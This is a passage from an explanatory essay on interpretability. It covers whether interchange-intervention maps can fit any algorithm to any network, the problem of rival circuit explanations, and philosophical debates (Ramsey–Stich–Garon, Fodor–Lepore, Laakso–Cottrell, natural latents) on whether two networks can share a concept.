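φ(d₁, d₂) = (d₁, 1 if d₁ = d₂ and 0 otherwise)

Its two coordinates are exactly B₁ and B₂. It is also invertible, because comparing B₁ with B₂ gives back d₂.

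For the input (1, 0, 1, 0), the hidden state is (0, 1), and φ turns it into (0, 0). If we swap in B₁ = 1, we get (1, 0). φ⁻¹ compares the two coordinates and sets d₂ to 0 because they differ. The circuit outputs no, as the algorithm predicts. Every other swap succeeds too, but φ⁻¹ does the comparing each time. The circuit has no step after this layer that compares B₁ with B₂.

No linear φ could pass every swap here if we count any output above 0.5 as yes, so requiring φ to be linear excludes this particular trick.

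### Any algorithm fits any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that a suitable φ exists far more generally. If φ can be any invertible function, then for any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task, some φ gives a perfect match. The theorem has four further conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text and digital images.
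- Every layer keeps all the information about the input, so no two inputs share a hidden state.
- In every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible answer.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.

To see why this works, suppose the inputs are numbered and a layer has two coordinates. Let φ turn the hidden state for input i into (i, i). Each coordinate then identifies the input, so either one determines every variable of the algorithm. Swapping in the first coordinate from another input j gives (j, i), which never occurs when the network runs normally. We can therefore let φ⁻¹ send (j, i) to any unused hidden state from which the later layers give the answer the algorithm predicts. We can't run out of such states, because there are uncountably many for each answer and only countably many pairs.

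The 16 inputs give 16 ordinary pairs and 240 mixed ones, so φ⁻¹ is in effect a lookup table with 240 extra entries. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting.

Even the most flexible φ can't restore lost information. The network with units h₁ to h₄ violates the second condition because it has the same hidden state for (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0), so no φ could recover x₁ from that layer. But when the conditions hold and we allow every φ, two networks that solve the same task match exactly the same algorithms, so asking whether they use the same algorithm tells us nothing about either network.

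### High scores on untrained networks

The theorem doesn't show that training would find such a φ. Sutter and colleagues tested this first on small networks that had learned the equality task with lists of numbers instead of bits. With a linear φ, accuracy for the algorithm with B₁ and B₂ fell substantially in the third layer, suggesting that both variables were easier to find in the earlier layers. When φ was itself an invertible neural network, accuracy was nearly perfect in all three layers, and the apparent difference in location disappeared. With the most flexible φ, accuracy exceeded 80% even on a network with random weights.

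They also tried an algorithm that copies the first item into a variable. Its accuracy was about 50% with every kind of φ, no better than guessing, although the hidden states seemed to contain the item. They suspect φ was too small. So a poor score with a flexible map doesn't prove the information is missing.

Their second task used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Given a text such as "Ann and Bob went out. Bob gave the ball to", the model should continue with "Ann". The algorithm's only variable records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Only the two largest models learned the task. Yet with a flexible φ, the accuracy was nearly perfect for randomly initialized models of every size. For the two smallest models, the accuracy was lower after training than before. A model with random weights can't do this task, so φ must be supplying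 much of what looks like the algorithm.

The researchers measured these scores on sentences they hadn't used to train φ, so φ was not just a lookup table for its training examples. But accuracy was low when the test sentences contained only new names. Sutter and colleagues say that further study is needed to explain why the maps generalise.

### Rival explanations with simple maps

Restricting φ doesn't guarantee a single explanation either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for variables only in single units and groups of units, without rotating anything. Their networks were small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

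The researchers first looked for circuits, which are parts of the network that still give the right answers when everything else is removed. They found 85, and each circuit's units could be interpreted as logic gates in an average of 536 ways. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of units that passed every interchange intervention. They found 159 ways to locate the algorithms' variables, with at least one for each algorithm.

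One circuit can have two interpretations. Suppose two units have the values x + 2y and 2x + y, where x and y are binary inputs. If we count values above 1.5 as 1, the units hold y and x. If we use cutoffs of 0.5 for the first unit and 2.5 for the second, they hold "x or y" and "x and y". Either pair is enough to compute XOR. Interventions would rule out at least one of these readings, because the two readings predict different answers after some swaps. But the 159 results above had already passed intervention tests.

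The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two units to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm search. The median fell when a network had to learn several logic gates at once, though only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

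These totals exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as rivals if they place the same algorithm in different units, so spare or duplicate units add to the total. More seriously, two different algorithms passed every intervention on the same network. Passing every intervention therefore isn't enough to identify the algorithm, though the networks were too small to show how often this happens in language models.

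### Are linear maps justified or only convenient?

The main argument for linear maps is that a layer's output is usually multiplied by a matrix next. If a linear map can extract a variable, the next layer could extract it in one step. Geiger and colleagues call this a decent heuristic for what later parts of a system can easily use.

The Pythia results give it some support. In the 410-million-parameter model, the linear map's accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own ability at the task and was close to perfect only after full training. An eight-layer φ was nearly perfect throughout, even on the untrained model. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards linear representations, but they can't formalise the intuition. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so it too may have learned part of the task.

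Some networks store variables in nonlinear ways. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. A vector's direction represented the symbol and its size represented the position, so the vectors for symbols in different positions could lie on the same line. They knew of no comparable case in a pretrained language model. The circle of weekdays doesn't qualify, because a linear map can still pick out the plane that contains it.

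Requiring a linear map from a network to a variable can be reasonable even when requiring one between two networks is too strict. This is the case for networks A and B, which store the same four features in different opposite pairs.

Linearity is therefore more than a convenience, but it still assumes that networks store information linearly, and a search that allows only linear maps can't test that assumption.

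### Charging for complexity

Another option is to allow flexible maps but penalise their complexity. Researchers faced the same choice with probes, since a complex probe can memorise the answers instead of reading them from the network. Sutter and colleagues list several proposals from that debate, such as measuring how much a probe can memorise or how short a description it allows. None of these proposals settled how much complexity a given gain in accuracy should justify.

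We can avoid this problem by comparing the same kind of φ on a trained network and an untrained one. In the largest Pythia model tested, maps with only one or two layers reached perfect scores as the model trained. Training therefore made the variable easier to find with a simple map, which the eight-layer map's score couldn't show.

Simplicity helps less when choosing between rival explanations of one network. It didn't single out one explanation in Méloux and colleagues' experiments, and they ask whether one extra node is a good reason to reject an explanation that proposes an entirely different algorithm.

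### Respecting the rest of the network

The φ in the proof can use any hidden state that leads to the right answer, including states the network itself never produces. We could instead require the later layers to carry out the algorithm's remaining steps. The circuit with d₁ and d₂ would fail this requirement, because after its hidden layer it only copies the answer.

Geiger and colleagues similarly suggest that useful maps should rely on parts that are "native to how the system works". They don't define this precisely, but they offer a test. Suppose we find B₁ and B₂ in a network using pairs of shapes and faces, and then show the network a pair of arrows. If the coordinates for B₂ correctly register whether the arrows match, we can predict what the network will answer. We have no particular reason to expect a φ fitted only to familiar inputs to work on arrows. The maps for Pythia similarly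 failed on new names.

They also cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how models would do on altered versions of a task. This is a stronger test than using held-out examples of the same kind. It may still leave more than one explanation, because two different maps can both work on the new inputs.

### Accepting more than one explanation

We could also accept that the answer depends on what we want to know. Méloux and colleagues point out that several explanations may be good enough if the aim is to predict or control a network. For Geiger and colleagues, whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which class of maps is allowed. They are willing to accept even the unrestricted class, since φ still lets someone control the network's answers in terms of the algorithm's variables. But they don't think every such match explains much.

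This is consistent, but the claim then has to state which maps are allowed. "The network computes B₂" is true of the circuit with d₁ and d₂ if we allow every invertible φ, but false if we allow only linear ones, so two researchers who agree about everything in the circuit could still disagree about whether it computes B₂.

### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to test whether two networks share an algorithm without first working out what it is. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their method, Congruity, approximates this as follows:

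1. Make variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect how it does the task. These variants should keep the original's algorithm.
2. Check whether each network's hidden states are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. Closeness here means how well a linear map predicts one set of hidden states from the other.
3. Repeat with new variants. The score is 0 if a network's own variant is always closer and 1 if it is closer half the time.

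The test of Congruity used six hand-written transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count. Each transformer had 100 variants. Transformers with the same interpretation scored high against each other. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting methods, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting.

They also compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task of working out who receives something. The average scores within the two families were 0.73 and 0.92, while the average between them was 0.13. This agrees with earlier studies, which found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models. But models in the same family also have similar architectures and training data, which could make their hidden states more alike even if they use different algorithms.

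Congruity doesn't remove the need to choose a class of maps. Sun and Toneva say that an interpretation always depends on a chosen level of abstraction, and that hidden states provide less information about the interpretation when many circuits can implement it. If we allow every map, as in the theorem, nearly any circuit can implement nearly any interpretation. They use linear similarity because it is easy to compute, and note that other measures are possible.

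This choice can affect the result. If the variants of network A keep its pairing of features, a linear map can predict A's hidden states perfectly from theirs, but not from network B's. B's variants are likewise closer to B than A is. The congruity of the two networks would therefore be 0, even if their later layers used the same four features in the same way.

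## Can two networks share a concept without a shared location for it?

Philosophers have argued since around 1990 about whether two networks that store the same information in different places have anything in common besides their answers. They have mostly had people in mind. Two people can both believe that dogs have fur, although no two brains are wired alike.

### Two networks that store the same belief

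Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that two networks may not share a concept if they have no shared location for it. Their target was folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining what people do by their beliefs and desires. It treats each belief as a separate state with a meaning, which can affect behaviour on one occasion and stay idle on another. Ramsey and colleagues call this view propositional modularity. For example, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Inspector Clouseau may believe that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train is out of service, and he could infer from either belief that the butler is lying. Common sense assumes that there is a fact about which belief he used.

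They trained a small network to judge 16 sentences. Ten were true, such as "Dogs have fur", and six were false, such as "Fish have legs". The network had 16 input units (eight for the animal and eight for what it has), four hidden units and one output unit. Training stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. They then trained a second network in the same way, but added a 17th sentence, "Fish have eggs".

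Both networks store the information that dogs have fur. But each network uses many weights to judge any one sentence, and each weight affects its judgments of many sentences. The differences between the two networks were spread widely, so nobody could point to the part that stored the extra sentence. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that the networks that store "Dogs have fur" have "no projectable features in common" that the theory of such networks can describe. A projectable feature supports general laws, such as being made of copper, which lets us predict that an object will conduct electricity.

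Ramsey and colleagues concluded that if human memory works like these networks, then beliefs don't exist, just like phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things released. Philosophers call this position eliminativism. Ramsey and colleagues took no view on whether memory does work this way.

The comparison between the two networks is weaker than it looks because it uses the raw weights, whose arrangement depends on the arbitrary order of the hidden units. Two networks' weights could look quite different even if their hidden units match one to one. This doesn't affect the argument's other claim, that even a single network has no separate part for each sentence.

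### Looking for the belief somewhere else

Ramsey and colleagues considered three other places where the belief might be. The first is a hidden code. A computer can scatter a sentence over many memory addresses, yet someone who understands the system can still delete only that sentence. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that finding such a code in their networks would seriously undermine their argument, but thought it was up to their critics to find one.

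The second candidate for the belief is the pattern of hidden activations. When the first network receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units have the activations (21, 75, 73, 12). But the network has only one such pattern at a time, and the pattern lasts only while the network is processing the sentence. People hold many beliefs at once, and they can believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials, mostly without thinking about it.

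The third is the network's disposition to produce that pattern when it receives the sentence. A disposition lasts even when nothing triggers it, just as dry sugar is still soluble. However, the dispositions for different sentences all come from the same weights. If Clouseau's memory worked this way, we couldn't say that his belief about the hotel was active while his belief about the train was idle.

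Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, replied that beliefs can be separate causes without each having its own part of the network. She compared them to the gene for sickle-cell anaemia. In genetics, the gene is a distinct item with a distinct effect. The chemical structure that makes it up may have no distinct role in the laws of biochemistry, but nobody concludes that the gene doesn't cause the disease. In the same way, a belief could be a distinct cause in psychology even if the theory of networks has no term for the weights and activations that underlie it.

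Egan also cites a simple distributed network, described by Forster and Saidel, in which a single representation can be added or deleted. So spreading a representation over many weights doesn't always prevent it from being removed separately. Methods such as ROME, which rewrites single facts in a language model, also support this conclusion, provided that an edit leaves other facts unchanged. Neither example shows that the 16-sentence network has a separable code. Egan also doesn't resolve the original comparison, because he allows two networks to share a belief but doesn't say what inside them makes this true.

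In *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, Shea (2003) proposes that clusters of activation vectors, rather than single units, carry meaning, which makes clusters a candidate for what two networks share when they share a concept. After training, a layer's activation vectors often fall into clusters, and the next layer treats nearby vectors alike. On Shea's proposal, a cluster stands for a property that its inputs share and that matters for the network's task. NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English text, had separate clusters for vowels and consonants, although its task was to pick out individual sounds.

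Shea mainly argues that clusters explain how networks handle new inputs. If a new input has the right property, it can land in an existing cluster, and the network then gives the right answer. Failures fit the same explanation. One network learned to recognise photographs of tanks but failed on a new batch. It had learned to detect a difference in light, because the original photographs with tanks had all been taken in the morning and those without tanks in the afternoon.

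Networks with different weights can share clusters, and rotating or reordering the units doesn't change the clusters. But they may be too coarse to be beliefs. In Ramsey and colleagues' two networks, for instance, one cluster might contain every true sentence about dogs and cats. Both networks would share this state, but it wouldn't be the belief that dogs have fur. Shea accepts that the account doesn't extend to thoughts built from separate concepts.

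### When do two state spaces have the same dimensions?

The philosopher Paul Churchland had proposed a similar view, state-space semantics, in which a concept is a position in a space of possible activations, and two concepts are similar if they are close together. In one of his illustrations, each face has a position in a space with three dimensions, one of which could be the width of the nose, and similar-looking faces are near each other.

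This works within one space, but since 1992 Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore have asked how it could work between two. In *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999), they point out that nearness depends on the choice of dimensions. If we replaced nose width with the weight of the face's owner as a dimension, neighbouring faces would no longer look alike. So before we can say that your concept and mine have the same position, we have to know that our dimensions stand for the same properties. But whether two things stand for the same property is the question the theory was meant to answer.

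Networks have the same problem, because their units needn't correspond or even be equal in number.

In *How Can I Know What You Think?*, Laakso and Cottrell (1998) proposed a way to compare networks without matching their dimensions. They ran the same inputs through both networks, measured the distance between every pair of hidden activation vectors in each, and correlated the two lists of distances. Researchers now call this kind of method representational similarity analysis (RSA). Because it uses only distances, it works for layers of different sizes and gives the same result if either activation space is rotated.

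### Networks that see colours differently

Laakso and Cottrell trained networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They wanted to imitate species with different senses, so they described the samples in four ways:

- The real code gave the intensity of the light at 12 wavelengths as numbers between 0 and 1.
- The binary code wrote each of these intensities as eight binary digits, which made 96 inputs.
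- The Gaussian code spread each intensity over five units, with the most active units nearest to its value.
- The sequential code numbered the samples from 1 to 627 and used the three digits as inputs.

The sequential code is less arbitrary than it sounds, because the samples were in order of colour. In the first experiment, every network had three hidden units, and there were five networks for each code. Networks that used the same code but started from different random weights had correlations above 0.87. The table compares networks that used different codes:

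| Codes compared | Correlation between the inputs | Correlation between the hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Real and Gaussian | Nearly 1 | Above 0.8 |
| Binary with real or Gaussian | About 0.6 | Above 0.8 |
| Sequential with any other | Close to 0 | Somewhat lower |

The first row is weak evidence, since the two kinds of network received inputs with almost the same geometry. The second is stronger evidence, because the hidden layers were more alike than the inputs.

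The second experiment varied the number of hidden units from one to ten, using a fuller version of the real code with 61 wavelengths and a variant of the sequential code. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. Among the rest, networks of different sizes trained on the same code had an average correlation of 0.934, for both codes. The hidden layers' correlation with the inputs averaged only 0.23 for the real code and 0.33 for the sequential one, so the networks hadn't simply copied their inputs. Networks trained on different codes had a correlation of only about 0.3, which Laakso and Cottrell thought was probably due to shorter training.

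According to Shea, the two researchers published another study in 2000 that compared the rank order of the distances instead of their sizes. They again found similar arrangements in networks with at least three hidden units.

These results show that networks of different sizes can arrange colours in nearly the same way, but not how much of the agreement goes beyond the five labels. Suppose every network put all the samples of one colour at a single point, with the five points about equally far apart. Any two networks would then have a correlation close to 1, simply because they sorted the samples into the same groups. To rule this out, we could compare distances only between samples of the same colour. The 0.3 in the second experiment shows that sharing a task doesn't guarantee a high score.

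### Why matching distances may not be enough

Churchland called Laakso and Cottrell's work a decisive answer to Fodor and Lepore's challenge. Fodor and Lepore replied that a dimension of a neural space is the activity of one neuron, while a dimension of a semantic space is a property such as hardness. In their view, Laakso and Cottrell had at best explained how creatures with different numbers of neurons can be in similar brain states, which leaves open whether similar brain states have similar meanings.

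Suppose we change the toy example so that one network has units for red and round, another has units for large and round, and the red objects in our test set are exactly the large ones. Every distance matches, so the correlation is 1, but the networks represent different properties. As with stitching, we could detect this only by testing objects that are red but not large, or large but not red.

We also can't distinguish red from round using distances alone. In the original toy network, the white brick, red brick, red ball and white ball form a square. Reflecting the square so that the red brick and the white ball change places leaves its shape the same. Laakso and Cottrell avoid this confusion by labelling each point with the input that produced it, so we identify the red brick's corner by its link to the input and not by the geometry.

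Churchland accepts, in a passage that Shea quotes, that a point's meaning depends on its causal relations to the outside world as well as its position relative to other meaningful points. Fodor and Lepore ask why causal relations alone can't determine meaning. If a dimension stands for redness because red things affect it, then a state could stand for dogs because dogs cause it, and its position would add nothing to its meaning.

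Two networks can also represent the same features with different distances between them. Networks A and B, for example, store four features in opposite pairs but pair them differently. When one feature is active at a time with the value 1, the vectors for an opposite pair are 2 apart and those for any other pair are √2 apart. Since the networks have no opposite pair in common, the correlation between the six distances in A and the six in B is −0.5, although each feature can be read from either network.

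Fodor and Lepore's own examples concern minds with different beliefs. Suppose my concept of a rock has a position on three dimensions: hard or soft, black or white, and heavy or light. Your concept has the same position on these three, but you also have a dimension for how alive things are, and you think rocks are livelier than turtles. It would be odd to say that we have the same concept just because our positions agree on the dimensions we share. Laakso and Cottrell's measure could detect this difference if the test included both rocks and animals, because rocks would be nearer to animals in your space than in mine. But the measure gives only a degree of similarity, and doesn't determine how much two spaces can differ and still share a concept.

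Fodor and Lepore doubt that any degree of similarity would be enough for two networks to share a concept. Someone who wants a diamond won't accept a stone that merely resembles one, so we can't explain their choice with a concept that is only similar to the concept of a diamond. They also argue that if a pattern of activity makes an animal flee, the same pattern in the same neurons may have some other effect, or none, after we add more neurons to its brain. So even if two networks have matching hidden vectors, they may not use them in the same way.

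Shea's proposal avoids some of these objections because it uses distances only to pick out the clusters. A cluster's meaning comes from what its inputs have in common. Networks A and B would then have clusters with the same four meanings, despite the correlation of −0.5. On this view, a high correlation is evidence that two networks have similar clusters, but it isn't what gives those clusters the same meanings.

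### A variable that every good model must contain

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) use probability theory instead of distances. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make exactly the same predictions about two pieces of data, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the connection between X₁ and X₂ with an internal variable called a latent, a broader use of the word than in work on SAEs. The two agents may use very different latents, so Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that hers is a function of Bob's, whatever his is.

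Their answer involves two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once we know the latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so learning one tells us nothing more about the other.
- **Redundancy:** the latent can be worked out from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

A latent that meets both the redundancy and mediation conditions is a natural latent. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two patches of a picture of a bicycle, related only by having the same colour. The colour meets the redundancy condition because each patch shows it. It meets the mediation condition because, once we know the colour, we can't learn anything more about one patch from the other.

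If Alice's latent is natural and Bob's meets the mediation condition, the proof is short:

1. By redundancy, Alice's latent equals f₁(X₁) and also f₂(X₂), for some functions f₁ and f₂. These two quantities are therefore always equal.
2. Fix the value of Bob's latent. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are now independent, and so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂).
3. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. If each were "red" half the time and "blue" half the time, they would disagree half the time.
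4. So each value of Bob's latent goes with a single value of Alice's, which makes hers a function of his.

For example, Bob's latent might combine the bicycle's colour and the scratches in the first patch into one scrambled number. We could still work out the colour from that number.

Redundancy is also necessary if the guarantee must cover every latent Bob might use. He could use X₁ itself, since X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁ and, by the same reasoning, of X₂. If both agents have natural latents for the same data, each latent is a function of the other, so the two differ only in how they label the values.

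In this precise sense, two systems can share a concept without a shared location for it. The theorem involves no units, directions or distances. Identifiability theorems for trained networks usually determine a whole layer up to a limited class of maps, whereas this one concerns a single variable and allows any function. Allowing any function also makes it a weak claim about what Bob represents, because if his latent is X₁ itself, he has the colour only in the sense that the picture has it.

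### Translating between a coin's bias and its flips

Natural latents are rarely exact in practice, so Wentworth and Lorell also work out what happens when the conditions hold approximately. In their example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 flips. She initially considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. Once we know the bias, the two batches are independent, so the bias meets the mediation condition exactly.

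The variable to translate is the median of the first batch, that is, whether most of its flips were heads. The second batch usually but not always has the same median, so the median meets the redundancy condition only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure the error as the average uncertainty about the first batch's median that remains after we see the second batch. It is 0.058 bits, where 1 bit is the uncertainty about one flip of a fair coin.

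A rough calculation explains this number. A batch of 1,000 flips determines the bias to within about 1/√1000, or 0.03. The median is hard to predict only if the bias is within 0.03 of one half, as it is for about 6% of possible coins. For those coins the uncertainty is about 1 bit, so the average over all coins is about 0.06 bits.

The bound in the approximate theorem is the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, which gives 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. An agent that represents the coin's bias can therefore work out the median with at most this much uncertainty on average. For a variable with two values, the best guess is then wrong at most 6% of the time. Nearly all of these errors involve coins that are close to fair.

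The translation doesn't work in reverse. If most flips were heads, the bias might be 0.6 or 0.9, so an agent that keeps only the median can't determine the bias. The median also fails the mediation condition, because once the median is known, the exact number of heads in one batch still helps to predict the number in the other. The median is therefore not a natural latent, even though any agent whose latent explains the connection between the batches must be able to recover it approximately.

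The bias comes closer to being a natural latent, since both batches give nearly the same estimate of it. But no finite number of flips determines its exact value, so we would have to round it. If we round finely, many coins lie near a boundary between two rounded values, and the batches often disagree about them. If we round coarsely, the batches still depend on each other after we know the rounded value. Wentworth and Lorell discuss this kind of case only informally, using a die. They note that treating the rolls as two large batches is better than treating them as 1,000 separate pieces of data, because the error bound grows with the number of pieces.

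### Do trained networks meet the conditions?

*Natural Latents* contains proofs and worked examples but no tests on trained networks. It mentions the success of merging models and the Platonic Representation Hypothesis as signs that networks converge on shared concepts. Neither shows that the shared concepts are natural latents, and the evidence for convergence is disputed.

The conditions are also hard to apply to a language model. Suppose X₁ is the text so far and X₂ is the next token. The model computes the next token's probabilities from its last hidden vector alone, so that vector meets the mediation condition under the model's own predictions. But few interesting features of a text can be recovered from the next token alone, so the redundancy condition fails.

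If X₂ is instead a long continuation, we can often recover the text's topic from either part. However, a single hidden vector no longer mediates between the two parts, because the model can also use its stored states for all the earlier tokens. The full set of stored states does mediate between them, but it may preserve almost everything in the text, so it would be unsurprising if we could recover the topic from it.

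The theorem also assumes that both agents make the same predictions and that we can divide the data in the same way for both. Separately trained networks make only roughly the same predictions. And for a given division of the data, there may be no natural latent. An exact one exists only if we can compute some quantity from each part separately and that quantity accounts for all the dependence between the parts. For example, two halves of an article share a topic, but also an author, a style and names. The topic could pass the redundancy test because we could infer it from either half, but it wouldn't be a natural latent because the halves would still be dependent given the topic.
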